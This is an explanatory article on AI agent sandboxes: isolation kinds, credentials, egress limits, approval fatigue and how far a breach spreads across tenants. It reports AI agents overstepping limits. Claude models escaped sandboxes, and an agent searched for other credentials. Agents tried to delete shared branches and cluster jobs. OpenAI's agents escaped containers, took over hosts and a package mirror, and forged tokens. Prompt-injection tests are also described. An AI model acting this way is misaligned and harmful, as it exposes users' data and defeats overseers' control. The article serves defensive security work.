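# Security questions for platform builders, developers and security teams to ask about AI agent sandboxes

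## What an agent sandbox is and the nine questions asked about it

An AI agent sandbox is a restricted environment in which an AI agent runs code. It limits which files the code can read or change and which other computers it can contact, so that a mistake or an attack does less damage. Some sandboxes do this much better than others, but the differences are hard to see from a product page. *Your AI Agent Will Run Untrusted Code. Now What?* (Cohen and Fogel, 2026), published on Pillar Security's blog on 25 February, sets out nine questions that people who build, use or approve these sandboxes should ask.

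### Why an agent that runs code needs containing

An agent is a language model connected to tools. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) uses the programmer Simon Willison's definition that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". The software around the model sends it the user's request and a description of the available tools. The model answers with the name of a tool and some arguments, such as a command to type into a terminal. The software runs the command, adds the output to the conversation and sends everything back to the model, which picks the next step. The loop ends when the model signals that it has finished or the loop reaches its step limit.

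A coding agent on a developer's own computer usually runs these commands with the developer's own rights, so it can open the same files and use the same network connection. It also takes in a lot of unchecked material. Cohen and Fogel list software packages, model weights, code snippets from search results and whole repositories (project folders) that users supply. Some packages run code as soon as someone installs them. An agent cut off from all of this would be of little use, so Cohen and Fogel treat the access as given and ask how to contain the consequences.

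*How we contain Claude across products*, an engineering article by Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, names three possible sources of harm: user misuse, model misbehaviour and external attackers. A user may intend harm, or may tell the agent to run a destructive command without understanding it. A model may do something harmful that no one requested. Anthropic has seen Claude models escape a sandbox to finish a task, and it warns that more capable models make fewer plain errors but are better at finding ways around restrictions. An external attacker may attack the software that runs the agent, or may use prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in content that the agent reads.

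Suppose a developer asks an agent to set up a project from GitHub, and the project's README contains a line telling AI assistants to send a settings file to an outside address. The model receives that line in the same stream of text as the developer's request and may treat the line as part of the job. A malware scanner would find nothing in the README because it contains only prose.

Having a person approve each action and training the model to refuse harmful ones both help, but some harmful actions still get through. Anthropic found that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved roughly 93% of permission prompts and paid less attention to each one as the number grew. On a prompt injection benchmark, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt, but 5 to 6% of the time after a hundred attempts that adapted to the model's defences. In an internal Anthropic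 exercise in February 2026, a researcher emailed an employee a prompt that looked like routine work but included a request to send cloud credentials to an outside address. The employee ran it. In 25 repetitions, Claude sent the credentials 24 times, because the instruction came from the user and contained nothing unusual for a filter to detect.

This is the argument for a limit that does not depend on anyone's judgement, including the model's. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) distinguishes what a model can be persuaded to do from what the operating system allows. Even an attacker who has completely persuaded the model gains nothing if the operating system blocks the action. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) goes further and argues that designers must treat the agent as potentially malicious and enforce the rules from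 outside it. In practice, this means the sandbox does not have to work out whether a dangerous command came from a careless user, a misbehaving model or a poisoned README.

### Four kinds of isolation

Every program on a computer relies on the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls files, memory, devices and network connections. To open a file, a program sends the kernel a request called a system call. Code that takes control of the host's kernel controls the host, so the main thing to know about any sandbox is what separates the agent's code from that kernel. Cohen and Fogel surveyed 14 products and sorted them into four kinds.

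#### Containers

A container is a group of processes to which the host's kernel gives a private view of the file system and of the other processes on the machine. The processes still send their system calls to the same kernel as everything else on the host. In *AI Code Sandboxes*, a comparison of five sandbox products, Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026) observed this in Daytona, the container-based one, where code that looked up the kernel's version got the host's exact version string. Code in the sandbox can therefore exploit any published kernel flaw that an ordinary program can trigger, until someone patches the host. *Tracekit Box* (2026), which describes a rival design, points out that a kernel bug in one container also affects all the others that share the kernel.

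The boundary also breaks if the container runtime, the program that sets up the container, fails. Rashidi gives the example of a 2024 flaw in runc, a widely used runtime. The runtime left open a reference to a directory on the host, and a specially made container could use it to reach the host's files. Its developers have since patched the flaw.

#### User-space kernels

The second kind puts a substitute kernel between the sandboxed code and the host's kernel. The best-known example is gVisor, an open-source project. Its central component, the Sentry, runs as an ordinary program and handles the sandboxed code's system calls itself. When the code requests its process number, for example, the Sentry looks it up in its own table without calling the host's kernel. Some requests do require the host, and for those the Sentry makes its own system call from a short permitted list. Andronchik and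 Lokhmakov counted 84 entries on that list.

The gVisor project says that an attacker must defeat both the Sentry and the host's kernel to escape, and that the two share no code. Cohen and Fogel caution that gVisor's own correctness now matters a great deal. Compatibility is also limited, because the Sentry reimplements Linux from scratch and programs can't use features it lacks. Wang and Zheng (2026), in *Sandlock*, also point to slower system calls, which developers notice when they compile software.

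#### MicroVMs

A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own complete kernel. The processor helps isolate it from the host, and a program called a hypervisor or virtual machine monitor handles the few requests that must pass between them. A microVM is a stripped-down virtual machine that starts quickly. Firecracker, the best-documented one, uses the virtualisation support built into Linux but replaces QEMU, the usual monitor, which has more than 1.4 million lines of code. According to *Firecracker*, the paper that presents the design, a microVM starts running application code in under 125 milliseconds and adds less than 5 MB of memory per container.

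Prasakis (2026) explains in *SideKernel* that code controlling everything inside a microVM, including its kernel, would still have to break the monitor to reach the host. Cohen and Fogel rate microVMs the strongest of the four kinds, and the gVisor project calls virtual machines the gold standard. However, Abdollahi and colleagues report that agents have escaped from both virtual machines and containers by exploiting misconfigurations and software bugs.

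Products of the same kind can also differ in how much of the kernel they expose. Andronchik and Lokhmakov took 14 kernel functions associated with known families of attack and tested how many of them code in each sandbox could reach. Code could reach 7 in E2B, which uses Firecracker, 12 in arrakis, another microVM product, and 11 in Daytona, which is a container. These counts show that "it runs in a microVM" is an incomplete answer, but they don't show that arrakis is weaker than a container. Reaching a function is not the same as escaping the sandbox, and in a microVM much depends on the version of the inner kernel.

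#### Operating-system rules

In the last kind of sandbox, the host's kernel checks the agent's processes against rules about files and network connections, without a second kernel or a container. Macs use Seatbelt for this. Linux has Landlock, which any process can use to restrict itself, even without administrator rights, according to the kernel's documentation (Salaün, *Landlock*, 2026). Bubblewrap, another Linux tool, gives a process a private view of the file system and network. Claude Code uses Seatbelt and bubblewrap.

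This boundary fails if a rule is too permissive or if the kernel that enforces it has a flaw, because the code still calls that kernel directly. The documentation for gVisor, a competing design, describes such code as "only one system call away from host compromise". Prasakis is more careful, saying that whether Seatbelt is weaker than a microVM depends on the threat, and he leaves the question open. The answer is clearer for platforms that run code for many customers. Cohen and Fogel say that such platforms cannot rely on these rules, and Wang and Zheng, who built a sandbox out of them, agree that a microVM "remains the right answer" where customers may be hostile to each other.

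### What isolation costs

Published start-up times are easy to find and hard to compare.

| Kind of isolation | Cohen and Fogel | Wang and Zheng |
|---|---|---|
| Container | about 90 ms (Daytona) | about 300 ms (Docker without administrator rights) |
| User-space kernel | no figure | about 200 ms (gVisor) |
| MicroVM | about 150 ms (E2B) | about 100 ms (Firecracker) |
| Operating-system rules | no figure | about 30 ms (bubblewrap and the similar tool firejail); about 6 ms (Sandlock) |

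The two columns conflict on whether a container starts faster than a microVM. They cover different products, and Wang and Zheng ran start-up tests only on Docker and on Sandlock, the tool they were presenting. Still, operating-system rules seem to be by far the quickest to start, and the other three kinds all seem to start in a fraction of a second.

For many uses that fraction hardly matters, because fetching software takes far longer. In *Readie*, Sivaraman, Li and colleagues (2026) timed a sandbox that needed three common Python packages and had nothing stored on the machine in advance. It took 17.4 seconds to become ready, including 15.0 to download and unpack the packages and 2.1 to start the container and load them. A platform builder who picks a container over a microVM to save 60 milliseconds may be reducing the wrong part of the delay.

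Developers have more reason to care about sandbox startup time. An agent may run dozens of short commands a minute. If each command needs a new sandbox that takes 300 milliseconds to start, thirty commands a minute add nine seconds of waiting to every minute of work. Keeping one sandbox open for the whole session avoids most of that delay.

Inconvenience is probably the larger obstacle. Developers have to move files in and out, make a web server that the agent starts inside the sandbox visible to the browser outside it, and set up their tools and logins again. In an informal survey by Prasakis, 68 respondents used coding agents. Only 26 of them currently used a sandbox, and 35 never had. Of the 33 who had used one, 8 had trouble with networking, 8 disliked setting everything up from scratch, and 7 found file sharing hard or slow. Prasakis recruited from his professional network, a start-up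 community and his university, and he treats the results as anecdotal. Still, a third of these respondents worked in security, and such a group would probably use sandboxes more than most.

MicroVMs carry some running costs too. Cohen and Fogel mention memory use and limits on session length, which is 24 hours at E2B.

### Mounts, credentials and egress allowlists

A new sandbox is nearly empty. Someone has to let things in to make it useful, and most of the nine questions are about what they let in.

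A mount is a file, folder or device from outside the sandbox that appears inside it. The usual one is the workspace, the project folder the agent is meant to work on. Mounts can have their own limits. In Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, a mounted folder can be read-only, read-write, or read-write with deletion blocked. In every mode, the mount deliberately gives the agent access to the folder, so the sandbox's isolation does not protect the folder from the agent.

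A credential is anything that proves a caller's identity to a service, such as a password, an access key for a cloud account or the SSH key a developer uses to log in to a server. Developers' machines tend to hold many credentials, in files under the home folder or in environment variables, which are settings a program receives when it starts. Code that can read a credential can copy it, and the copy generally works from any other computer until somebody cancels the credential. The cleanest protection is to keep the credential out of the sandbox entirely. Prasakis does this in SideKernel, a microVM sandbox for Macs, with a small program on the host that adds the key to the agent's requests after they leave the sandbox.

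An egress allowlist names the network destinations that code in the sandbox may contact. The sandbox blocks every other address. A typical list includes the service that runs the model, a package library and perhaps a documentation site. *Tracekit Box* describes lists of domain names as the common way to limit where an agent may connect. Without such a limit, code that has read a secret can send it anywhere.

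### The nine questions

Cohen and Fogel base the choice of a sandbox on two questions: what are you isolating from, and what are you isolating with? The first question is about the threat. For code supplied by unknown users, they recommend a microVM and some means of detecting violations. For third-party packages that run scripts on installation, they recommend several layers of defence, and for prompt injection, they recommend restricting network access and file reads. The second question is about what shares the sandbox with the agent. This includes production credentials in environment variables and, if the agent can read the whole file system, credential files. It also includes anything a command prints, because that output goes back to the model and so may leave the machine.

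They think the answer to the second question can cancel the benefit of a good answer to the first. They say that a microVM with cloud credentials mounted in it is hardly more secure than a container with the same credentials. This is true for stolen keys but debatable for other kinds of damage.

The nine questions apply this to three groups of people. Platform builders are organisations that run sandboxes for many customers, known as tenants, on shared infrastructure. They should ask:

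1. If the isolation fails, does the damage reach one customer's data or everyone's?
2. Can tenants influence what the platform mounts into their sandboxes?
3. How does the platform detect attempts to escape from a sandbox, and how does it respond?

Developers here are people who run a coding agent, mostly on their own machines and with their own accounts. Their questions are:

4. Which credentials are present in the development environment?
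5. Can the agent read the whole file system?
6. What does the sandbox mount by default?

Security teams approve, configure and monitor the agents that other people in an organisation use. They should find out:

7. Does the sandbox restrict reading, or only writing?
8. What would detect a violation of the sandbox's boundary?
9. Who controls the configuration: the vendor, the platform team or the end user?

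Pillar sells security products for AI systems, so it benefits if readers conclude that isolation alone will not protect them. But none of the questions mentions a Pillar product, and the concerns behind them also appear in Anthropic's account of its own failures and in the academic papers. The list is best read as a competent practitioner's checklist. Cohen and Fogel do not explain how they chose the nine questions or give model answers.

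Several of the questions raise the same issue with different people. Numbers 5 and 7 both concern read access, and number 4 determines how much harm that access could do. Numbers 3 and 8 concern detection, while 2, 6 and 9 concern who decides what enters the sandbox. None of the nine directly concerns where the code may connect, although the same article recommends network isolation against prompt injection. In the February exercise at Anthropic, the credentials were sent out over the network without any breakout.

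## What each of the three roles wants from a sandbox

A platform builder, a developer and a security team could disagree about whether the same sandbox works, because each has something different to lose.

### The platform builder

A platform builder runs code for strangers. It has to assume that some of them signed up to attack the others, so it protects each tenant from the rest and its own infrastructure from all of them. It can't hand any of this work to tenants, because asking a tenant to approve a risky command is pointless if the tenant wrote it.

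A platform builder also has good reason to distrust its own engineering. Anthropic is a platform builder when claude.ai, its chat product, runs code on Anthropic's servers. Most of the work before launch was traditional security work, such as network settings, logins between internal services and the software that manages the sandboxes. For the isolation itself, Anthropic used gVisor, which had already survived years of scrutiny from capable attackers, and focused its reviews on the newer parts it had built around gVisor. Its later experience supports that choice, because across its products the standard components held up and the flaws were in the parts Anthropic had written itself.

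For the platform builder, isolation adds overhead to every session, including the many in which no attack occurs. Modal, a platform that uses gVisor, runs more than 20,000 containers, according to Cohen and Fogel, so even a small overhead per sandbox adds up.

The platform builder fears that code from one tenant will reach another tenant's data or the platform's own systems. If an agent deletes its own tenant's project inside the sandbox, the platform builder can say that the isolation worked, but the tenant will probably see the deletion as a failure.

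### The developer

A developer's machine holds their unfinished work and credentials for most of the services they use. They trust the agent enough to give it a task, but they have less reason to trust the material it reads or its judgement about how far the task extends. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* includes two examples, adapted from an internal incident log, that didn't involve an attacker. In one, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", and it tried to delete branches on the shared server, although the user may have meant only the local ones. In the other, an agent hit a login error and began searching environment variables and settings files for other credentials it could use.

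The best argument against a strict sandbox is that an agent has to install packages, run tests and use a local database to be useful. A sandbox that blocks these slows the developer down today, while the theft it prevents may never happen. The same article calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance", because someone has to configure each new capability and anything that needs the network or the host breaks the isolation. The developer wants a sandbox that prevents a stolen key or a lost week of work but still lets the agent finish the task.

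Developers do want limits on agents, but they seem to resist having to set them up and work within them. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Participants were generally comfortable with low-risk, clearly bounded access, but set firmer limits on sensitive data, administrator rights, destructive actions and anything outside the task. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked developers what would make them give agents more autonomy, and more than half of the responses called for agents that are bounded, observable or reversible.

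Moving the agent off the developer's machine can reduce that work. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes a version of Claude Code that runs in a sandbox on Anthropic's servers. The developer's real GitHub login stays outside the sandbox, which holds a limited substitute. A proxy outside the sandbox checks each request, for instance to confirm that the agent is pushing code to the agreed branch, and then adds the real login. The agent has a server to itself and no access to the developer's laptop. A developer who depends on a local database or an unusual set of tools would have to recreate them on the server.

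### The security team

A security team is responsible for agents that other people run, and those people may be hundreds of employees, each on a separate laptop. Most of them are honest and competent, but the team can't count on all of them being careful every time. In Anthropic's February exercise, for example, the employee who ran the researcher's prompt thought they were helping a colleague.

The security team wants a boundary that holds no matter who is using the agent. It doesn't trust defaults it hasn't checked, including the vendor's, so it wants to verify that the sandbox is on and that users can't turn it off unnoticed. It also wants a record of what the agent did.

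Sandbox rules that get in people's way lead to exceptions, support requests and ill will, and if they are annoying enough, people go around them. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the payroll company Gusto adopted automated checks because constant permission prompts were pushing its engineers towards switching off permission checks altogether.

If an agent runs outside its sandbox for a month and nobody finds out, the security team has failed by its own standard, even if no harm results. The developer using the agent might still consider the month productive.

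### Anthropic's three designs

In May 2026 Anthropic described how it contains agents in three products. The products make a useful comparison because the same company built all three but chose a different way to contain agents for each group of users.

A claude.ai user may never have seen a shell command. Anthropic doesn't ask users to judge commands, because the code runs in a gVisor container on its servers. Each session has its own file system, which is deleted afterwards. This setup keeps the possible damage small, but it also means the agent can't open files on the user's computer or keep a workspace from one session to the next.

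Claude Code's typical user is a developer who can read shell commands and knows which ones delete whole folders, so Anthropic thought users could judge the agent's requests. At launch, the agent could read files freely but had to ask before it changed a file, ran a command or used the network. Within weeks, Anthropic saw users paying less attention to these requests, a problem it calls approval fatigue. It then added an operating-system sandbox that lets the agent write to the workspace without asking and blocks network access by default. This boundary still depends partly on the user. A privileged process outside the sandbox determines whether to restrict each command, and a tired user or a persuasive injected prompt can get that process to run a command unrestricted.

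Anthropic doesn't expect the office workers who use Claude Cowork to know whether a command that finds and deletes every temporary file is safe, so their approval would mean little. It therefore chose a boundary that is always on, a virtual machine that can access only the folders mounted into it. The user's credentials stay in the host's keychain, the encrypted store for passwords. In the first version, the whole agent ran inside the virtual machine, and no program outside could grant it an exception.

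In that strict version, Cowork stopped working entirely whenever the virtual machine failed to start, and it couldn't help the user find out why. Anthropic then moved the agent loop, the software that exchanges messages with the model and carries out its requests, onto the host and left only code execution inside the virtual machine. It also moved out the local MCP servers, small programs that connect an agent to other software, because they were hard to audit inside the virtual machine and some needed to reach programs on the host.

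Anthropic says that moving the agent loop had little effect on security, because the virtual machine still controls which files and network the code that the agent runs can access. This seems fair for that code, but the connectors now run outside the virtual machine like any other installed program, and Anthropic relies on administrators to decide which ones to allow.

| | claude.ai | Claude Code | Claude Cowork |
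|---|---|---|---|
| Typical user | anyone | developer | office worker |
| Where code runs | Anthropic's servers | the user's machine | a virtual machine on the user's machine |
| What separates it from the host | gVisor | Seatbelt or bubblewrap | a hypervisor |
| What the user must judge | no commands | shell commands | no commands |
| Overhead | starting a container | low | starting a full virtual machine |
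| Blast radius, according to Anthropic | the container on the server | the local workspace | the mounted workspace |

The blast radius is everything the code could read, change or contact after a protection fails. The one Anthropic lists for Claude Code looks too small because, according to the article itself, the sandbox confines writing to the workspace but lets the code read other files on the machine.

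Anthropic draws a general rule from the three products: "Match isolation strength to the user's capacity for oversight." The rule explains why an office worker gets a virtual machine and a developer gets prompts. But a developer may have that capacity and not use it, approving a command without reading it even though they could explain exactly what it does. There is now a fair amount of evidence on how often this happens.

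### What the approval figures show

In August 2026 Anthropic updated its figure for the share of permission prompts that Claude Code users approve, from 93% to 97%. An attentive user would approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless, so neither figure proves that users are careless.

Anthropic also found that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before starting a task, so they don't approve everything they see. But the gap between 3% and 39% is weak evidence about security. People reject a plan because they would rather do the job another way, which is seldom a reason to reject a single command.

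The same article reports a more informative experiment. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and gave them coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

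These testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose from a mistake, so they may have been less careful than developers would be with their own work. Each tester also saw only one dangerous prompt, so the drop from 17% to 5% compares different people. But the refusal rate was only 13.6%, so developers could do much better than the testers and still miss most dangerous commands.

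Anthropic had a reason to publish this, because it was replacing manual approval with auto mode, in which a second model checks the agent's actions and blocks those it considers dangerous. In the experiment, auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic had earlier found that auto mode missed 17% of a separate set of 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. Its earlier article called auto mode "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully. The later article doesn't contradict this, because it compares auto mode with what typical users do. A company deciding whether to adopt auto mode needs to know which kind of user it employs, and most companies probably overestimate how many careful ones they have.

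Anthropic reports that Claude Code's sandbox cut permission prompts by 84%. It measured this in its own internal use, so its employees' projects and habits may explain part of the result. A developer who used to see 100 prompts a day and now sees 16 is interrupted less, but nobody has shown that they read the remaining 16 more carefully. The reduction is valuable for security because the operating system now enforces limits on the commands that no longer need approval. Removing the same prompts without a sandbox would have saved as much time but made the developer less safe.

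People supervise an agent differently as they gain experience with it. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which covers use from late 2025 to early 2026, people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns (stretches of work between the agent starting and stopping) that users interrupted rose from 5% to about 9%. Anthropic interprets this as a sign that experienced users have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in.

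That may be right, but interruptions increase only slightly in absolute terms. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports the same data under the heading that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". People who reach 750 sessions also liked the product enough to keep using it, so they may have differed from other users from the start.

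Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 user interruptions by reason. In 32% of them, the user was supplying missing technical context or a correction, and in 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Stopping something dangerous isn't among the five common reasons Anthropic lists, although some of the corrections may have done that. Interrupting can stop a bad redesign halfway through, but it comes too late once a password has been copied.

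All of these figures come from the company that sells the product. The independent evidence is thinner and self-reported, but it is consistent with them. In August and September 2026, Wu and colleagues recruited developers through social media, referrals and the paid research site Prolific. They kept 203 of 583 submissions after discarding duplicates, admitted bots and, above all, rushed responses. Among the developers who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without a close look. That measure is broad, since one type of action is enough to count, and the sample doesn't represent developers in general. Still, the result suggests that good habits in code review don't carry over to permission prompts.

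They found that developers who knew of security or privacy incidents approved actions without close review more often than those who didn't. This may be because heavy users of agents hear about more incidents. Knowing about incidents probably doesn't make people careless, but the finding gives security teams little reason to hope that an awareness course will get developers to review actions more closely.

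Salerno and colleagues also warn designers that if a tool stops asking for approval after someone has approved the same request twenty times, it may be turning a tired person's clicks into a permanent rule.

### How many developers use a sandbox

If approvals are this unreliable, it matters how many developers have other protection. The best available figure is rough and comes from the informal survey that Prasakis ran for SideKernel. Of the 68 respondents who used coding agents, 26 (38%) were running them in a sandbox and 7 had stopped doing so.

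He thinks real adoption is probably well below 38%, because his sample leaned towards people who know about security. His survey also has a bias in the other direction, because some of the 35 people who said they had never used a sandbox may have had some isolation. Seven of them said the sandbox built into their coding agent was enough for them. They seem to have thought the question was about separate tools such as Docker Sandboxes, the most common choice among current users.

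The 35 respondents could choose several reasons for not using a sandbox, and 21 said they had never considered it. Eleven said they didn't know of a good option, and only 4 had looked into it and found it too difficult. Sandbox users complain about the hassle of setting up files and networking, but that can't have put off people who had never thought of trying one. It matters more for keeping users, since six of the seven people who had given up said the security benefit wasn't worth the effort.

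These groups are tiny, but the two problems call for different remedies. Having the sandbox on by default when the developer installs the agent would reach the people who have never thought about it. The others will keep using a sandbox only if it gets in their way less. The number of people exposed is growing. Wu and colleagues cite Stack Overflow surveys in which 31% of developers reported using AI agents in 2025 and 59% did in a smaller follow-up in April 2026.

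### Where the roles conflict

A sandbox can be both convenient and restrictive. Claude Code's sandbox gave developers fewer interruptions and a firmer limit. The two goals conflict when the job needs something outside the sandbox. For example, SideKernel automatically makes any web server started inside it reachable from the host, because respondents had complained about networking. Prasakis accepts the risk that a malicious agent could expose a harmful service in the same way. A security team might reasonably reject that tradeoff, but it is probably a good one for a developer who would otherwise use no sandbox.

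Isolation also makes an agent harder to watch. Cowork's virtual machine hides the agent's activity from the endpoint detection software that many security teams depend on. Salerno and colleagues found that practitioners understood their agents mainly through what they could see and review, such as file changes and logs, and were much less sure about what happened behind the scenes. A sandbox with poor logs makes it even harder for developers to know what an agent did. For platform builders, the difficulty is partly trust, since a tenant may not want the platform looking through its code, even for a good reason.

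The hardest conflict is over who sets the rules. Developers know what their projects need, and a central rule written by someone who has never seen those projects will sometimes block legitimate work. But the settings developers choose themselves are often very loose. According to Anthropic, 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a permission prompt. Many of these rules allowed any Python or Node program, which in practice means allowing almost anything.

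Thinking about rules in advance doesn't seem to help users much. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Some approved each action, some left the review to a model, and some wrote policies about which consequences to allow. The policies blocked less overreach than either of the other methods.

This weakens the argument that developers, left to themselves, will set sensible limits, though it doesn't show that a security team would write better policies. Anthropic's own products lean towards central control for large customers. Administrators can set the permission mode for a whole organisation, add actions that auto mode must always refuse, or turn auto mode off. Anthropic also held back the new default for Enterprise customers to give administrators time to review it. A reasonable compromise is for the security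 team to set the few limits that no project should need to cross, such as a ban on sending credentials to an outside address, and leave the rest to the people doing the work.

### When one organisation holds two roles

A company that hosts agents for its own staff is both a platform builder and a security team. Its agents often have broad access to systems that staff share, so weaker isolation is risky even though colleagues are unlikely to attack each other.

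Anthropic, which is in this position itself, describes an employee who told an agent to "cancel my job". The agent searched the company's computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, though it could have been someone else's. In a more serious case, which Anthropic reported in August, Claude tried to stop processes in about two thousand pods (groups of containers) and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors. Auto mode stopped it. If a company isolated its employees' agents from each other only as much as it distrusted the employees, it would have no protection against either accident.

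A company that holds both roles can read the logs, change the configuration and tell its staff what to do more freely than a public platform can with its customers. The danger is that the people who built the platform also approve it. Someone else should ask them the security team's questions, even if that person works closely with them.

A developer who works alone also has to do the security team's work. Nobody else will check the settings or read the logs, so the defaults matter more than any feature that needs regular attention. If the project becomes a service that runs code for other people, the developer becomes a platform builder with other people's data to protect. A sandbox built from operating-system rules may have been adequate while the laptop and the keys on it belonged to the same person, but it may not be once a second customer signs up.

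## If isolation fails, is it one customer's data or everyone's?

An escape from a sandbox usually exposes the customers who share the same machine. A stolen credential that works for every customer exposes all of them, and the thief may not need to escape the sandbox to use it. So to answer Cohen and Fogel's first question, a platform builder needs to know both what kind of sandbox it uses and what an attacker could reach from there.

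### How far each failure reaches

If an attacker fully controls the code in one tenant's sandbox but doesn't break out of it, that tenant may lose its files and any credentials it brought in, but other tenants lose nothing. Something like this happened in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and datasets. On the way, they took over a container that a customer was running on Modal. According to OpenAI's technical report, Modal confirmed that its "platform and isolation were not compromised in any way". This is weak evidence for the strength of gVisor, which Modal uses, because the agents wanted the container as a base for reaching Hugging Face and had little reason to break out of it.

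The next layer is the host. An attacker who controls it can generally read the files and memory of every sandbox on it, which exposes the data of every tenant on that machine. In OpenAI's research environment, agents used a published kernel flaw to escape one container and take full control of the host. That environment ran OpenAI's own research jobs, and OpenAI says the incident didn't affect customer data. But the jobs shared services much as tenants do, so platform builders can learn from what went wrong.

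An attacker who controls one host doesn't automatically control the others, but if hosts accept connections from each other, one weak login or unpatched program is enough to spread the damage. Rules that block those connections help only if something outside the compromised host enforces them. After the July incident, OpenAI put a second set of network controls around its clusters (groups of machines that work together), separate from the controls on each sandbox. It also took steps to stop a compromised job from changing its own network rules.

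Sandboxes also depend on shared services. A package mirror, for example, keeps copies of public software so that sandboxes can install it without contacting the internet. Anyone who takes over the mirror can alter the software it supplies. In OpenAI's environment, many jobs used the same credential for the mirror, and agents exploited flaws in the mirror to gain administrator rights over it. In a separate attack, agents got the mirror to store their own software under the name of a trusted item. OpenAI found no evidence that another job ran that software. On a commercial platform, every tenant that fetched the item could have received hostile code without anyone breaking into its sandbox.

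A logging service that collects output from every tenant's agents also collects any passwords those agents print. A sandbox that can contact a package service extends its reach to whatever that service can contact. GitLab (2026), which sells software development tools, points out that companies can have this problem even if they don't test AI models.

The last layer is the control system, the software that creates sandboxes, assigns them to hosts and attaches storage. It needs wide permissions, so an attacker who takes it over can probably reach every tenant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents went from full control of one machine to administrator access over part of the company's cloud, and could read 956 secrets stored inside OpenAI.

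Hugging Face's own customers were exposed in a similar way. The agents obtained signing material, which a service uses to prove that a login token is genuine, and forged a token that let them download a private file from a user's account. A strong password would not have protected that user. OpenAI describes access to selected private data, which is far less than everything on the site. But a signing key may open every account on a platform, so a platform that loses one has to work out which accounts were at risk.

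### A worked example

A hypothetical platform has 2,000 tenants, each running one sandbox. Each host holds 50 sandboxes, so the platform needs 40 hosts. One tenant is an attacker.

If an attacker escapes a sandbox on a host shared by 50 tenants, they control that host, whether the platform uses containers or microVMs. A microVM makes the escape less likely, but a successful escape still exposes the other 49 tenants.

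Now suppose the platform gives every sandbox the same storage credential, one that gives access to every tenant's files. The attacker can find it in their own sandbox and read the data of all 2,000 tenants without escaping, whether the sandbox is a container or a microVM.

The table shows how many tenants each failure exposes, counting the attacker's own account. The first two rows assume that the host doesn't store the shared credential.

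| What happens | Shared hosts, one credential for all tenants | Shared hosts, one credential per tenant | One tenant per host, one credential for all tenants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Container escape | 50 | 50 | 1 |
| MicroVM escape | 50 | 50 | 1 |
| Theft of a credential from a sandbox | 2,000 | 1 | 2,000 |
| Escape to a host that stores credentials | 2,000 | 50 | 2,000 |

A fair comparison also needs the likelihood of each failure. Excluding the attacker's own account, the stolen credential exposes 1,999 tenants, about 41 times as many as the 49 the escape exposes. The credential is therefore the bigger risk unless an escape is more than about 41 times as likely as the theft.

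Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the yearly chance of a container escape is 10%, of a microVM escape 1%, and of someone stealing the shared credential from a sandbox also 1%. The expected number of other tenants exposed each year is then 4.9 from container escapes, about 0.5 from microVM escapes and 20 from the credential. Replacing the shared credential would prevent 20 expected exposures a year, compared with about 4.4 for moving from containers to microVMs.

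The result changes if the credential is on the host and the sandboxes can't read it. An escape then exposes every customer, so containers produce about 200 expected exposures a year and microVMs about 20. The stronger sandbox prevents about 180 exposures a year, far more than before, because it is the only thing protecting the credential. A builder that has to keep a powerful credential on its hosts for a while has a good reason to pay for microVMs during that time.

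### What makes the totals smaller

Per-tenant credentials do the most to limit the damage if isolation fails. The storage service accepts each credential for only one tenant's files, so an attacker who steals it from a sandbox gets only data the sandbox's owner could already read. Claude Cowork applies the same principle within one user's account. Anthropic gives each session's virtual machine its own token with reduced permissions, and can revoke that token without revoking the user's login.

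A system still has to issue these credentials. If it signs them with a key, anyone who steals the key may be able to forge a credential for any tenant, much as the agents did at Hugging Face. The all-tenant secret still exists, but the builder can now keep it on a separate system that never runs customers' code.

With single-tenant hosts, an escape exposes one tenant instead of 50. In the example, they also raise the number of hosts from 40 to 2,000, although each can be smaller. That may be too expensive for a cheap service but reasonable for a bank's account. As the table shows, though, a customer who pays extra for a dedicated host gets no protection against a stolen credential that works for every tenant, because the attacker can use it from another host.

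Short-lived sandboxes limit how much of each tenant's work an attacker can find, but they can expose more tenants. An attacker who breaks into a sandbox that is deleted after an hour finds at most an hour's work, while a permanent workspace might hold a year's. But suppose the platform replaces all 2,000 sandboxes every hour and assigns each new one to a host at random. An attacker who secretly controls one host sees about 50 tenants in the first hour and about 910 different tenants over 24 hours. Keeping each tenant on the same small group of hosts would reduce that number, and so would rebuilding the hosts often. Rebuilding once a day may not be often enough, because the agents at Hugging Face got from one worker process to administrator access across several clusters in less than 13 hours.

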